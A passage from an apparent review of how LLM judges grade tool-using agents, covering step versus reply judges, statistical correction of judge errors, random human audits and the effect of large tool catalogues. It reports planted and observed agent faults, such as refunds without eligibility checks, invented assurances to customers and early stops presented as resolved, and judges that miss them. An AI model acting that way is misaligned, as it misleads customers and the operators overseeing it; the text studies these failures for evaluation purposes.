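Here J is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of pairs. On the two refund runs, a reply judge that flags both gets 1 − 1 = 0, while a step judge that flags only the shortcut gets 1 − 0 = 1.

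| Planted fault | Reply judge, recall | Reply judge, Δ | Step judge, recall | Step judge, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before finishing | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
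| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply judge had no way to detect them. Its recall on them still ranged from 34% to 76%, because it flagged some kinds of order more often than others. It often flagged replies that granted a refund, but it flagged none of the 50 clean replies about expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. Skipped checks and wrong amounts appeared to be the easiest faults to catch because they can occur only when the customer is due a refund.

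In October 2026, Mohammadi reran the reply judge with the same model and request wording, but on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on the same four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, while Δ stayed at zero. An evaluator who tracked only recall might have concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting these faults.

### Reading the steps and checking them

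The two judges differ both in what they read and in what they are asked. To separate these, Mohammadi ran all four combinations on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged, with these values of Δ:

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Reads every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction could make up for leaving out the steps, but the instruction also mattered. When the judge read every step but was asked only about the reply, it caught all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, 32 of the 50 invented product codes, and only 6 of the 50 redundant lookups. The last two faults do less visible damage, and the judge had no instruction to look for them.

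The step judge's major weakness was failing to catch assurances that the agent had made up. In one run, the agent follows the procedure and then tells the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." No tool result mentions a subscription. The judge approved all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

Mohammadi tested the judge with four invented sentences. It caught the one about a €10 voucher all eight times, but succeeded only once in 42 runs with the other three. A keyword search of its written reasoning suggests that it had usually considered the reply, and in at least 11 of the 41 misses it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. A separate prompt that compares each claim in the reply with the tool results might help, but Mohammadi did not test one.

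Even with no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an operator's runs were faulty, only 55% of the flagged runs would really be faulty. For the reply judge, that share would be 9%.

The step judge was also better at finding faults than at classifying them. It gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it found. Some of these labels were defensible, since a call that looks up the policy for an invented product code both has a bad argument and is useless. An operator who sends flagged runs to different teams by fault type would have to test the labels separately.

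### A smaller judge, and three votes

Llama 3.1 8B, given the same instruction to check each step, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, the highest in the study, but its Δ was −0.01. It still named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it was responding to the content of the runs even though its verdict was almost always the same. The study used only one prompt and one model of this size, so it can't show whether the model was too weak or the prompt didn't suit it.

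Taking a majority of three verdicts from the 14B step judge raised the time per run from about 10 to 30 seconds and brought no measurable gain. Recall was 84%, compared with 86% for a single verdict, and there was one false alarm. Voting helps when a judge's errors vary between attempts, but most of this judge's errors did not. For 32 of the 42 invented promises the vote missed, none of the three verdicts had flagged the run.

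Flagging a run if at least one of the three verdicts was a flag would have raised recall on invented promises from 16% to 36%, but also raised false alarms from one to two in 100. Mohammadi chose this rule after seeing the verdicts, so it needs to be tested on new data.

### When a model drives the agent

These results come from short scripted runs with seven tools and one fault each. Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5 14B drive the agent in 60 runs and labelled them with a rule-based program. The program found faults in 13 runs, all of which had stopped early.

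The step judge flagged only 6 of the 13 unplanted early stops, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted ones in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped and sent a reply that read as if the issue were resolved. The planted stops ended with a message promising a later answer, which made the fault much easier to spot.

The reply judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs (85%) and 18 of the 47 runs that the program had passed (38%). The step judge flagged six (46%) and four (9%). The reply judge therefore separated faulty from acceptable runs at least as well as the step judge did. The sample is very small, the same model drove the agent and judged it, and the four passed runs that the step judge flagged each repeat a call, which the rules cannot detect. Still, the step judge's large lead on planted faults is partly due to the many planted faults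 that never show up in the reply. To find out which judge will work better in practice, an evaluator has to plant the faults that real agents commit.

### Longer runs

Mohammadi's judges read only about six steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, which includes runs of up to 64 turns. A judge reads two runs on the same task and picks the better one. The benchmark has 1,171 pairs, each judge sees every pair in both orders, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

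Qwen-Plus had the best average, 70.0%. GPT-5 averaged 68.5%, with the best result on refusing unsafe requests (84.8%) but only 45.8% on hard planning tasks with several user turns. The pairs are difficult by design. For some, a language model made the text of a good run slightly worse but left the tool calls and their results unchanged.

Language models also supplied the labels that count as correct. Two people independently reviewed 291 pairs, and the agreement between them (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across the four kinds of task. These values don't measure how well the two reviewers agreed with the labels.

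A more independent test used version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which has its own grader. An agent produced four runs per task, and the judge, Qwen-Plus, picked one. Random picks scored 49.3%, Qwen-Plus's picks scored 55.1%, and perfect picks would have scored 61.5%. Qwen-Plus, which is right 70% of the time on difficult pairs, achieved about half of the possible improvement over random picking.

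On Plan-RewardBench, accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators fell below chance. Judges that compare two runs at once declined the most, probably because they have twice as much to read. But the drop must come from a handful of unusually long pairs, because the longest single run has 29,622 tokens, including the tool descriptions, and the average run lengths for the seven groups of tasks lie between about 1,200 and 6,600 tokens.

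Grouping the same results by number of turns gives a different picture. The scalar reward models in the last column are trained to give each run a single score:

| Turns | General LLM judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The general judges did better on the longest runs than on the shortest. But the kind of task also changes with length. The shortest runs mostly test whether an agent knows when not to use a tool, so neither breakdown isolates the effect of length.

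Longer documents also aren't consistently harder to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on reports, surveys, stories and other texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens. They divided each of six datasets into quarters by length. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets. On a fourth it peaked in the second quarter, and on the other two it showed no consistent decline. Some judges did better on longer stories.

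The judge's task seems to matter more than the length of the text. Giving judges a reference raised their average accuracy from 55% to 82% when they checked whether a final answer was correct, but it helped little with realistic research reports. When judges compared two texts, their preference could also depend on the order. Chen and colleagues swapped the order of story pairs, and GPT-4o-mini changed its preference on 79% of them and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. These results come from documents rather than agent runs, but evaluators can make the same swap when they ask a judge to compare two trajectories.

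An evaluator can test a judge for length bias by padding a good run with redundant steps and checking whether the judge prefers the padded version. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) includes this test for trajectories, along with eight others that corrupt a run, for example by swapping a tool's name or altering an argument. However, the paper reports results only for ordinary text, with one small judge, Qwen2.5 7B. The judge preferred the padded text in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%).

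In Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that on tasks that needed no tool, judges often marked down direct answers and preferred agents that made unnecessary calls. The judges also gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. Judges with this preference could reward many wasted calls in a catalogue of hundreds of tools, where an agent can always find something else to call.

### A stronger judge, compared with people step by step

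*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a far more capable judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on much longer runs. The agents operate a Linux desktop by mouse and keyboard instead of calling tools from a catalogue. Each of the 305 tasks has about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. The judge reads the entire run at once, including sometimes hundreds of screenshots, which takes about 145,000 tokens per task.

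People labelled every step, which took 5 to 20 hours per task. A second person independently labelled the same runs, which gives a human standard for the judge. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the yes and no answers, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
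| Is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge matched the human verdict on whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run 94.1% of the time, nearly as often as a second person did (95.6%). This agreement at 145,000 tokens is good evidence that length alone need not make a strong judge unreliable.

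Small errors still add up over nine subgoals. If the errors were independent, the judge would grade every subgoal correctly on about 57% of tasks, and the second person on about 66%. Errors probably cluster, which would raise both figures. But OSWorld-Pro's main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so one wrong verdict can change whether a task counts.

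The judge was much weaker on feasibility. A subgoal is infeasible if, for example, it requires a menu option that does not exist. People gave this label 15.3% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 9.7% of the time with no reasoning and only 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues suggest that the question is partly subjective, because an option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. Similarly, when a tool-using agent gives up because it found no suitable tool, a judge would need to know what else was in the catalogue to decide whether the task was feasible.

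### What carries over to stronger judges

Mohammadi shows that no model, however capable, can distinguish two runs with the same request and reply if those are all it reads. The 8B judge's failure is weak evidence about larger models. The perfect detection of the first four faults may not extend to real runs, since a real run can contain many doubtful steps and may have no clean original to compare it with.

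Large models can also be prone to believing the agent. DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than Qwen2.5 14B, accepted false claims of completion in LiveMCPBench. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at recognising completion in OSWorld-Pro, but it had screenshots of the result and a list of subgoals to check. These studies differ in too many ways to show whether GPT-5.6 Sol did better because it is a stronger model or because it had better evidence.

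All of these judges read a fixed record. A judge that can query the environment could gather its own evidence, and Mohammadi cites a 2025 study, *Agent-as-a-Judge*, in which a judge that inspected intermediate work outperformed an ordinary one. At the refund desk, a judge that read only the reply could still discover from the database that the agent paid €120 when the policy allowed €108, and that the customer has no subscription to cancel. But it would need the log to catch a skipped eligibility check, because skipping the check doesn't change the database.

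## Can a judge's errors be corrected when agents behave differently?

Evaluators can measure a judge's error rates on runs that people have labelled, then use those rates to adjust the pass rate it reports on all other runs. Doctors can use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The arithmetic is sound, but the correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every agent's runs.

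### The usual correction

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for disease screening in 1978. Let θ be an agent's true success rate, s the judge's sensitivity and t its specificity. The judge passes a share s of the successes and a share 1 − t of the failures, so its pass rate p is

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t)

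Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose s = 0.85 and t = 0.90 on the labelled runs. The judge then passes 25% of the runs of an agent that truly succeeds on 20%, and 70% of the runs of an agent that truly succeeds on 80%. The 60-point gap between the agents appears as only 45 points in the raw scores. The correction recovers the true rates of 20% and 80% exactly.

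The denominator, here 0.75, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

The formula is appealing largely because evaluators can label one set of runs and reuse s and t for every agent. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the labelled runs have a different success rate from the agent's, as long as s and t stay the same.

### A better agent ranked second

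Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of its tasks, but its runs are long and the judge recognises only 45% of its successes. Agent B succeeds on 50% of its tasks, and its short runs resemble the labelled runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity on its runs | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Judge's specificity on its runs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's pass rate | 31% | 47.5% |
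| After correction with s = 0.85, t = 0.90 | 28% | 50% |

The judge passes 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 31% of A's runs, and the correction turns this into (0.31 + 0.90 − 1)/0.75 = 28%. The correction gives B's exact success rate but still ranks B first. Dividing by 0.75 also widens B's false lead from 16.5 points in the raw scores to 22.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error. If s* and t* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the agent's own runs, then

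bias = [θ(s* − s) + (1 − θ)(t − t*)] / (s + t − 1)

For agent A, the bias is 0.60 × (0.45 − 0.85)/0.75 = −0.32, which accounts for the full drop from 60% to 28%. The two terms can also cancel, so a judge that misses more of an agent's successes but passes more of its failures may give the right rate by luck. The correction ranks the weaker of two agents higher when its bias exceeds the stronger agent's by more than the true gap in their success rates. Here the biases differ by 32 points and the true gap is 10.

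The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- The judge's chance of passing a run depends on the run's features and true outcome, not on which agent produced it.
- There are enough runs and labels to estimate p, s and t accurately.
- Youden's index on the labelled runs is not zero.

The formula therefore describes an error that remains no matter how much data the evaluator collects. Hiding the agent's name from the judge does not prevent this error, because different agents produce different kinds of runs.

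Asking the judge several times may not help either. If each vote has an independent 45% chance of passing any given success by agent A, a majority of three votes passes only 43% of those successes, while sensitivity on the labelled runs rises from 0.85 to 0.94. Specificity also rises, to 0.97, and the bias grows slightly, to −34 points. Real votes are not independent. In tests on two text datasets, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that predictions assuming independent errors missed a jury's accuracy by a median of 8 points on one dataset and 9 on the other.

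### How much judges' error rates vary

Ameur and colleagues cite figures from AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web-browsing runs with expert labels. They took the figures from an earlier reanalysis, which they did not rerun. The table shows sensitivity for three of the judges.

| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third, including runs that hit the step limit |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
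| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

The reanalysis calibrated the judges on all agents but one, then corrected the score of the agent left out. The biases ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 points.

Sensitivity fell about as much for GPT-4o-mini as in the example (0.40), and more for the other two judges. But the judges and agents are old, and the tasks involve web pages instead of tool catalogues. The figures also don't isolate the effect of length, because long runs may come from harder tasks or less orderly agents, and a run that hits the step limit looks like a failure even when the agent had already done what the user wanted.

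Newer judges have the same problem for other reasons. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software faults and tests check the result. The judges read only the description of the fault and the agent's code change, so the length of the run could not affect them directly. They still accepted failed changes from stronger agents more often, probably because those changes look more like successful ones. On the same tasks, the rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the top half of the 35 agents than for the bottom half.

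Li then used error rates measured on an old version of an agent to correct the new version's score, as a development team might. Over 20 pairs of versions, this raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5, and the corrected scores were worse than the raw verdicts in 59 of 60 cases. The correction divides by the judge's Youden index, and the judges' median indices were only 0.19 to 0.38, so any mismatch between the old and new error rates was multiplied by about three to five. Part of the added error is amplified sampling noise. In simulations where the judge's error rates were the same for all versions, the correction still increased the error, but by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 5.2.

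Checking the judge's error rates on each model beforehand gives some warning that a shared correction may fail. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting Youden's index for each model and the difference between models. On biology questions, one judge had an index of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind and the shared correction put it 33 points behind. On mathematics questions, the indices were closer and their difference was not statistically significant. The two models were almost tied in accuracy, yet the correction still put Gemma significantly behind. The shared correction can therefore be wrong even when the check finds no significant difference, especially when two models are close in accuracy.

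### Correcting each kind of run separately

An obvious fix is to measure s and t separately for long and short runs. For agent A, labels on long runs would show the sensitivity of 0.45, and the correction would give (0.31 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.45 + 0.90 − 1) = 60%.

A judge's errors can be corrected when agents behave differently if the evaluator knows which features affect the judge's accuracy and has labelled runs for every combination of those features. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups of runs, one for each combination of four length bands, four task families and three levels of tool use. A group qualified only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, the qualifying groups covered only 21% of the runs to be scored, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, they covered about 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points.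 A large tool catalogue would make correction harder if the judge's accuracy also depended on which tools the agent used.

When some kinds of runs lack enough labels to measure the judge's accuracy, an agent's success rate can only be given as a range. In one example, the runs with enough labels contribute 44.5 percentage points to the success rate, and the judge's accuracy is unknown on the remaining 20% of runs. Those runs might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming the judge was as accurate on the runs without enough labels as on short runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

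### Labelling a random sample of every agent's runs

A more dependable remedy is to have people label some of the runs being scored, chosen at random. The evaluator does this for each agent:

1. Give every run a known, non-zero probability φ of going to a person. This can be the same for all runs, or higher for some kinds.
2. Draw the sample by lot, and have people label those runs Y = 1 for success or Y = 0 for failure.
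3. Predict the label of every run, whether or not it is in the sample. The prediction m can use the judge's verdict and features such as length, but not the run's own human label.
4. For each labelled run, divide the prediction's error, Y − m, by φ. A run with a 10% chance of selection stands for ten runs, so its error counts ten times.
5. Add these weighted errors to the predictions and take the average over all n runs.

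In symbols, with R = 1 for a labelled run and 0 for any other:

estimated success rate = (1/n) Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ)]

Suppose agent A has 1,000 runs, people label a random 10% of them, and the prediction is the judge's verdict. The table shows what the sample would contain on average.

| Judge's verdict and true outcome | All runs | In the sample | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, success | 270 | 27 | 0 |
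| Pass, failure | 40 | 4 | −40 |
| Fail, success | 330 | 33 | +330 |
| Fail, failure | 360 | 36 | 0 |

The judge passed 310 runs. Subtracting 40 and adding 330 gives 600, the true number of successes. The evaluator did not need to know the judge's sensitivity or why it missed so many successes. A bad judge or a bad prediction makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

That guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses which runs to label at random, rather than picking those that look interesting or that users complained about. The human labels also have to be right, and on AgentRewardBench two experts agreed on only 89% of the runs they both labelled.

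Ameur and colleagues scored four agents 250 times in their main simulation. They applied the usual correction using the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration runs, so all of the correction's remaining bias came from differences between agents.

| | Usual correction | Random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 24.5 points | under 0.3 points |
| Average error in one evaluation | 16.8 points | 2.1 to 2.3 points |
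| 95% intervals that contained the true rate | 1.6% | 93.9% to 95.0% |

The usual correction never put all four agents in the right order. But the benchmark is semi-synthetic and did not use a live judge to grade real agents' runs. The researchers chose how strongly the judge's errors varied, so 24.5 points is not an estimate of the bias in a typical leaderboard. Audits left almost no bias, and this result is more general because it follows from the random sampling.

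### How many labels a judge saves

For agent A, the judge adds very little. With 100 labels, averaging the labels and ignoring the judge gives a typical error of 4.6 points. Using the judge's verdicts as predictions raises the error to about 5.8 points. Replacing each verdict with the success rate of runs that received it (87% for a pass, 48% for a fail) gives an error of 4.3 points.

Li found the same pattern with real judges. When people labelled both versions' results on 80 tasks, the interval for the difference between versions was 14.9 points wide without a judge. It was 19.8 points when the judge's raw verdicts were used as predictions, and 14.2 when a program tuned how much weight the verdicts got. The judge narrowed the interval by about 5% at best. Judges are especially weak in this comparison because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and only the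 tasks where their results differ show which is better.

Choosing which runs to label also reduces variance only slightly. The ideal rule is to label more of the runs whose outcomes are hardest to predict, and the evaluator uses a first round of labels to learn which runs these are. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, labelling uniformly at random had only 7.7% more variance than the ideal rule. With 20,000 runs, this two-round method still had 7.6% more, so most evaluators may as well sample uniformly.

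Human labels are expensive, so evaluators would like to avoid collecting them for each new agent. The evidence so far suggests that most of the accuracy of a corrected score comes from these labels. A judge is still useful for finding runs to inspect, or when it is much more accurate than the judges Li tested.

### Reporting a range of ranks

Unbiased estimates still have margins of error, which a leaderboard that sorts agents by their estimates doesn't show. A rank set lists every position an agent could hold. The agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of agents that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number that are clearly worse. In the table below, one agent is clearly better than another if its whole interval is above the other's.

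| Agent | Interval for success rate | Clearly better agents | Clearly worse agents | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% to 65% | 0 | 2 | 1–2 |
| C | 50% to 60% | 0 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | 44% to 54% | 1 | 1 | 2–3 |
| D | 30% to 40% | 3 | 0 | 4 |

For the ranks to hold with 95% confidence, all four intervals must be right at once with 95% confidence, so each must be wider than an ordinary 95% interval. The same method works with the ranges caused by missing labels.

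Related tasks can also make intervals too narrow. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent led to at least one false claim of a difference in 18.8% of trials. Grouping the tasks by project reduced this to 3.5%. Tasks that share an MCP server or a customer database could cause the same problem, since one fault may affect all of them.

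### Checking the results as labels arrive

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate when it is checked once. Labels usually arrive over days or weeks, so an evaluator may want to check the interval each morning and stop once one agent is ahead. Each extra check adds another chance of a miss, and an evaluator who stops at a striking result is more likely to stop on a miss. In 200 simulated series of up to 3,000 runs, checked after every run, ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of series.

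A confidence sequence is a set of intervals that stays valid however often someone looks at the data. A program can compute one by simulating a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against a particular success rate, say 60%. If 60% is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. The program repeats this for every possible rate, and the interval contains the rates against which the gambler has less than €20.

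In the same simulation, these intervals contained the true value throughout in 99.5% of series. At the end they were wider on average than ordinary intervals, so an evaluator who can wait for all the labels should use an ordinary interval. The guarantee also requires that tasks be drawn independently and that the agent not change during the evaluation.

### Do these errors change real rankings?

On phone tasks, a judge's errors can be corrected when agents behave differently. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 human-labelled runs by four agent models on tasks from six benchmarks. The researchers tested 30 judges, made by combining six judging methods with five models. When they ranked the 24 combinations of benchmark and agent model by success rate, the choice of judge could move a combination by up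 to 13 places.

Each combination has only 19 to 67 runs, and seven of the 24 human success rates lie between 49% and 54%. Two wrong verdicts in 20 runs can shift a rate by ten points, enough to move it past all the others in that range. The combinations also cover different tasks, so their success rates should not be read as a ranking of 24 competing agents.

Two judges with similar accuracy show what matters for ranking:

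| Judging method and model | Accuracy | Successes passed | Average error in success rates | Rank correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 98.2% | 17.3 points | 0.92 |
| AndroidArena with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% | 14.8 points | 0.69 |

The Qwen judge was far too lenient, so it overstated the agents' scores, but it mostly ranked them in the right order, probably because it was fairly even in how it treated them. The Claude judge's errors in the rates were slightly smaller, but its ranking was much worse. The most accurate judge, a simple method using Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 90.9% of runs and reached a correlation of 0.97.

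*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence in the other direction. The researchers tested nine agents on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages and compared three judges (GPT-4o, a Gemini 3.5 model and Claude Sonnet 4) with human labels on 400 items. The ranking of the agents was the same under all three judges and the human labels, even though the top three agents' main scores were within 1.2 points of each other.

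However, the judges had little opportunity to change that ranking. Programs did about 89% of the checks, such as whether a spreadsheet cell held the right value. Judges read only finished emails and notes, not trajectories, and the choice of judge changed the pass rate on those texts by at most 2.4 points. WorldBench therefore supports limiting judges to short texts that a program cannot check, but provides no evidence that judges rank agents reliably when they read whole trajectories.

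Li's test on τ-bench shows that a capable judge can reverse a comparison even when it reads whole conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of retail attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, according to the benchmark's database check. Three judges' verdicts also put Claude ahead, but GPT-6 Sol's put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

One cause was that the agents broke a rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this about seven times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o about once in every two. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful runs. It had been asked whether the agent followed the policy, which is a stricter test than the database check, so by that test these rejections were arguably correct. Evaluators can use human labels to correct a judge only after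 they have decided whether breaking such a rule counts as failure.

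## What happens to scores as the tool catalogue grows?

Even a score without grading errors would depend on which tools the evaluator gave the agent, often a small part of the catalogue. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two older benchmarks, ToolBench and τ-bench, expose at most 17 and 15 tools on any one task, although ToolBench's catalogue has more than 16,000. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 188 tools but offers about 128 on tasks that span several servers, because most models accept no more than that.

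| Benchmark | Catalogue | Exposed tools | Calls a task needs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-AgentBench | 188 | near 128 on multi-server tasks | one to several | 600 |
| MCP-Atlas | 220 | 10 to 25 | 3 to 6 | 1,000 |
| LiveMCPBench | 527 | whatever the agent's searches find | not fixed | 95 |
| MCPVerse | 552 | the few needed, about 220, or all 552 | 1 to more than 5 | 250 |
| TRAJECT-Bench | 1,228 | 70 to 258 in the main test | usually 3 to just over 10 | 5,670 |
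| PlanBench-XL | 1,665 | whatever the agent's searches find | 5 to 9 | 327 |

A benchmark with a large catalogue does not always test choosing among many tools. An agent on MCP-Atlas chooses among at most 25, so adding a thousand tools to the catalogue would change little if the evaluators still exposed 25. LiveMCPBench and PlanBench-XL test searching for tools at least as much as choosing among them.

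Comparing different tasks within one benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tools either. On MCP-AgentBench in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 61% of the single-call tasks confined to one server and 74% of those in the multi-server group, where it had far more tools to choose from. The two groups contained different tasks, so the higher score isn't evidence that extra tools helped.

### The same tasks with more tools

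A better experiment keeps the tasks fixed and adds distractors. Li, Song and colleagues did this at Alibaba Cloud in July 2026 with tools from ToolBench (*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*). Qwen3.6-plus saw every tool and had to pick the right one for each request. It succeeded 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640. Some of the drop may come from models calling no tool at all. In another of the team's measurements, the share of requests where this happened rose from 8% to 19% as the number of tools grew.

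Smaller models' scores can fall further, and with fewer tools added. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) summarises a 2025 study that found drops of 7% to 85% in tests with 49 to 741 tools, so there is no standard penalty per added tool.

Scores may not fall steadily as the catalogue grows. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific analysis, tested agents with six general tools, including search and a Python interpreter, and with larger sets of up to 170. Agents scored 9.8 points lower with the full set than with the six, but scores did not fall at every step in between. The added tools offered other ways to analyse the same data, with different assumptions about units or averaging, and agents sometimes combined results that were not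 comparable. This failure depends on the kind of tools added as well as the number.

### Running out of room to answer

The newest of these experiments, *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), gives an explanation for much of the loss. It tested 21 configurations in October 2026, each a model with a particular provider and settings. The tasks involve synthetic accounting, email, file and calendar records. Every task has six useful tools, which are always visible, and distractors bring the menu to 8, 32 or 128 tools. The distractors are near-copies of the useful tools but belong to another workspace, region or collection. Each request names the right workspace, region and collection, so a careful reader can always tell the tools apart.

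Going from 8 to 128 tools lowered success by 12.3 points in the main runs, where the harness removed the distractors once the agent had called a useful tool. When the distractors stayed visible throughout, success fell by 17.5 points.

But the harness also limited each response to 1,024 tokens and ended any run that hit this limit. That is enough for a tool call, but some providers count the model's reasoning towards the limit. With 128 tools on the menu, 411 runs hit the limit, 391 of them before the agent had called a tool. When the experimenters raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six configurations that hit it most often, those configurations' average loss from the larger menu shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7.

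The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, between 8 and 128 tools for six of the models.

| Model | Distractors removed after first useful call | Distractors stay | Runs that hit the limit at 128 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −2.1 | −11.1 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −18.1 | −20.8 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −52.1 | −50.0 | 67.4% |
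| GLM-5.3 | −53.5 | −59.7 | 56.2% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 lost no points, so choosing from 128 tools is no longer hard for the best models, at least when the request says exactly which tools apply. The response limit doesn't explain every loss. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18 points while hardly ever hitting the limit, and GPT-5.6 Terra lost 11 when the distractors stayed. Xu and colleagues raised the limit only in runs where the distractors disappeared, so the remaining 2.7 points may understate the loss in a harness that keeps showing every tool.

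A process grade would have misidentified the cause of these failures. The benchmark's grader checks a list of requirements in order and records the first one the agent missed. It recorded 849 failures to select the right tools, and in all 849 the agent had called no tools. Someone reading those labels might have tried to improve the tool descriptions, but most of the runs needed a higher response limit.

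### When extra tools help

MCPVerse shows that a larger menu can raise a score. Its tasks run in three modes. The agent gets only the tools that annotators judged necessary, or about 220 tools from the 32 servers that the tasks need between them, or all 552 tools from 65 servers. A fourth test uses a retriever. The model describes the servers it needs, and a search exposes the five that match best. These are success rates from 2025:

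| Model | Needed tools only | About 220 tools | All 552 tools | Five retrieved servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | not run | not run |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6% | 52.1% | not run | 39.8% |

Qwen gained eight points from tools that the annotators thought it did not need. In one task, Claude passed text to the expected tool instead of a true-or-false value, got an authorisation error and stopped without finishing. With 220 tools available, it made the same mistake but then finished the task with a general tool for fetching web pages, one of the extra tools that the annotators' definition counted as distractors. MCPVerse can give credit for this because it grades only the outcome.

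Claude's score then fell 18 points when the catalogue grew to 552 tools. Limited context space may have contributed here too, since the tool descriptions filled about 147,000 tokens of its 200,000-token window.

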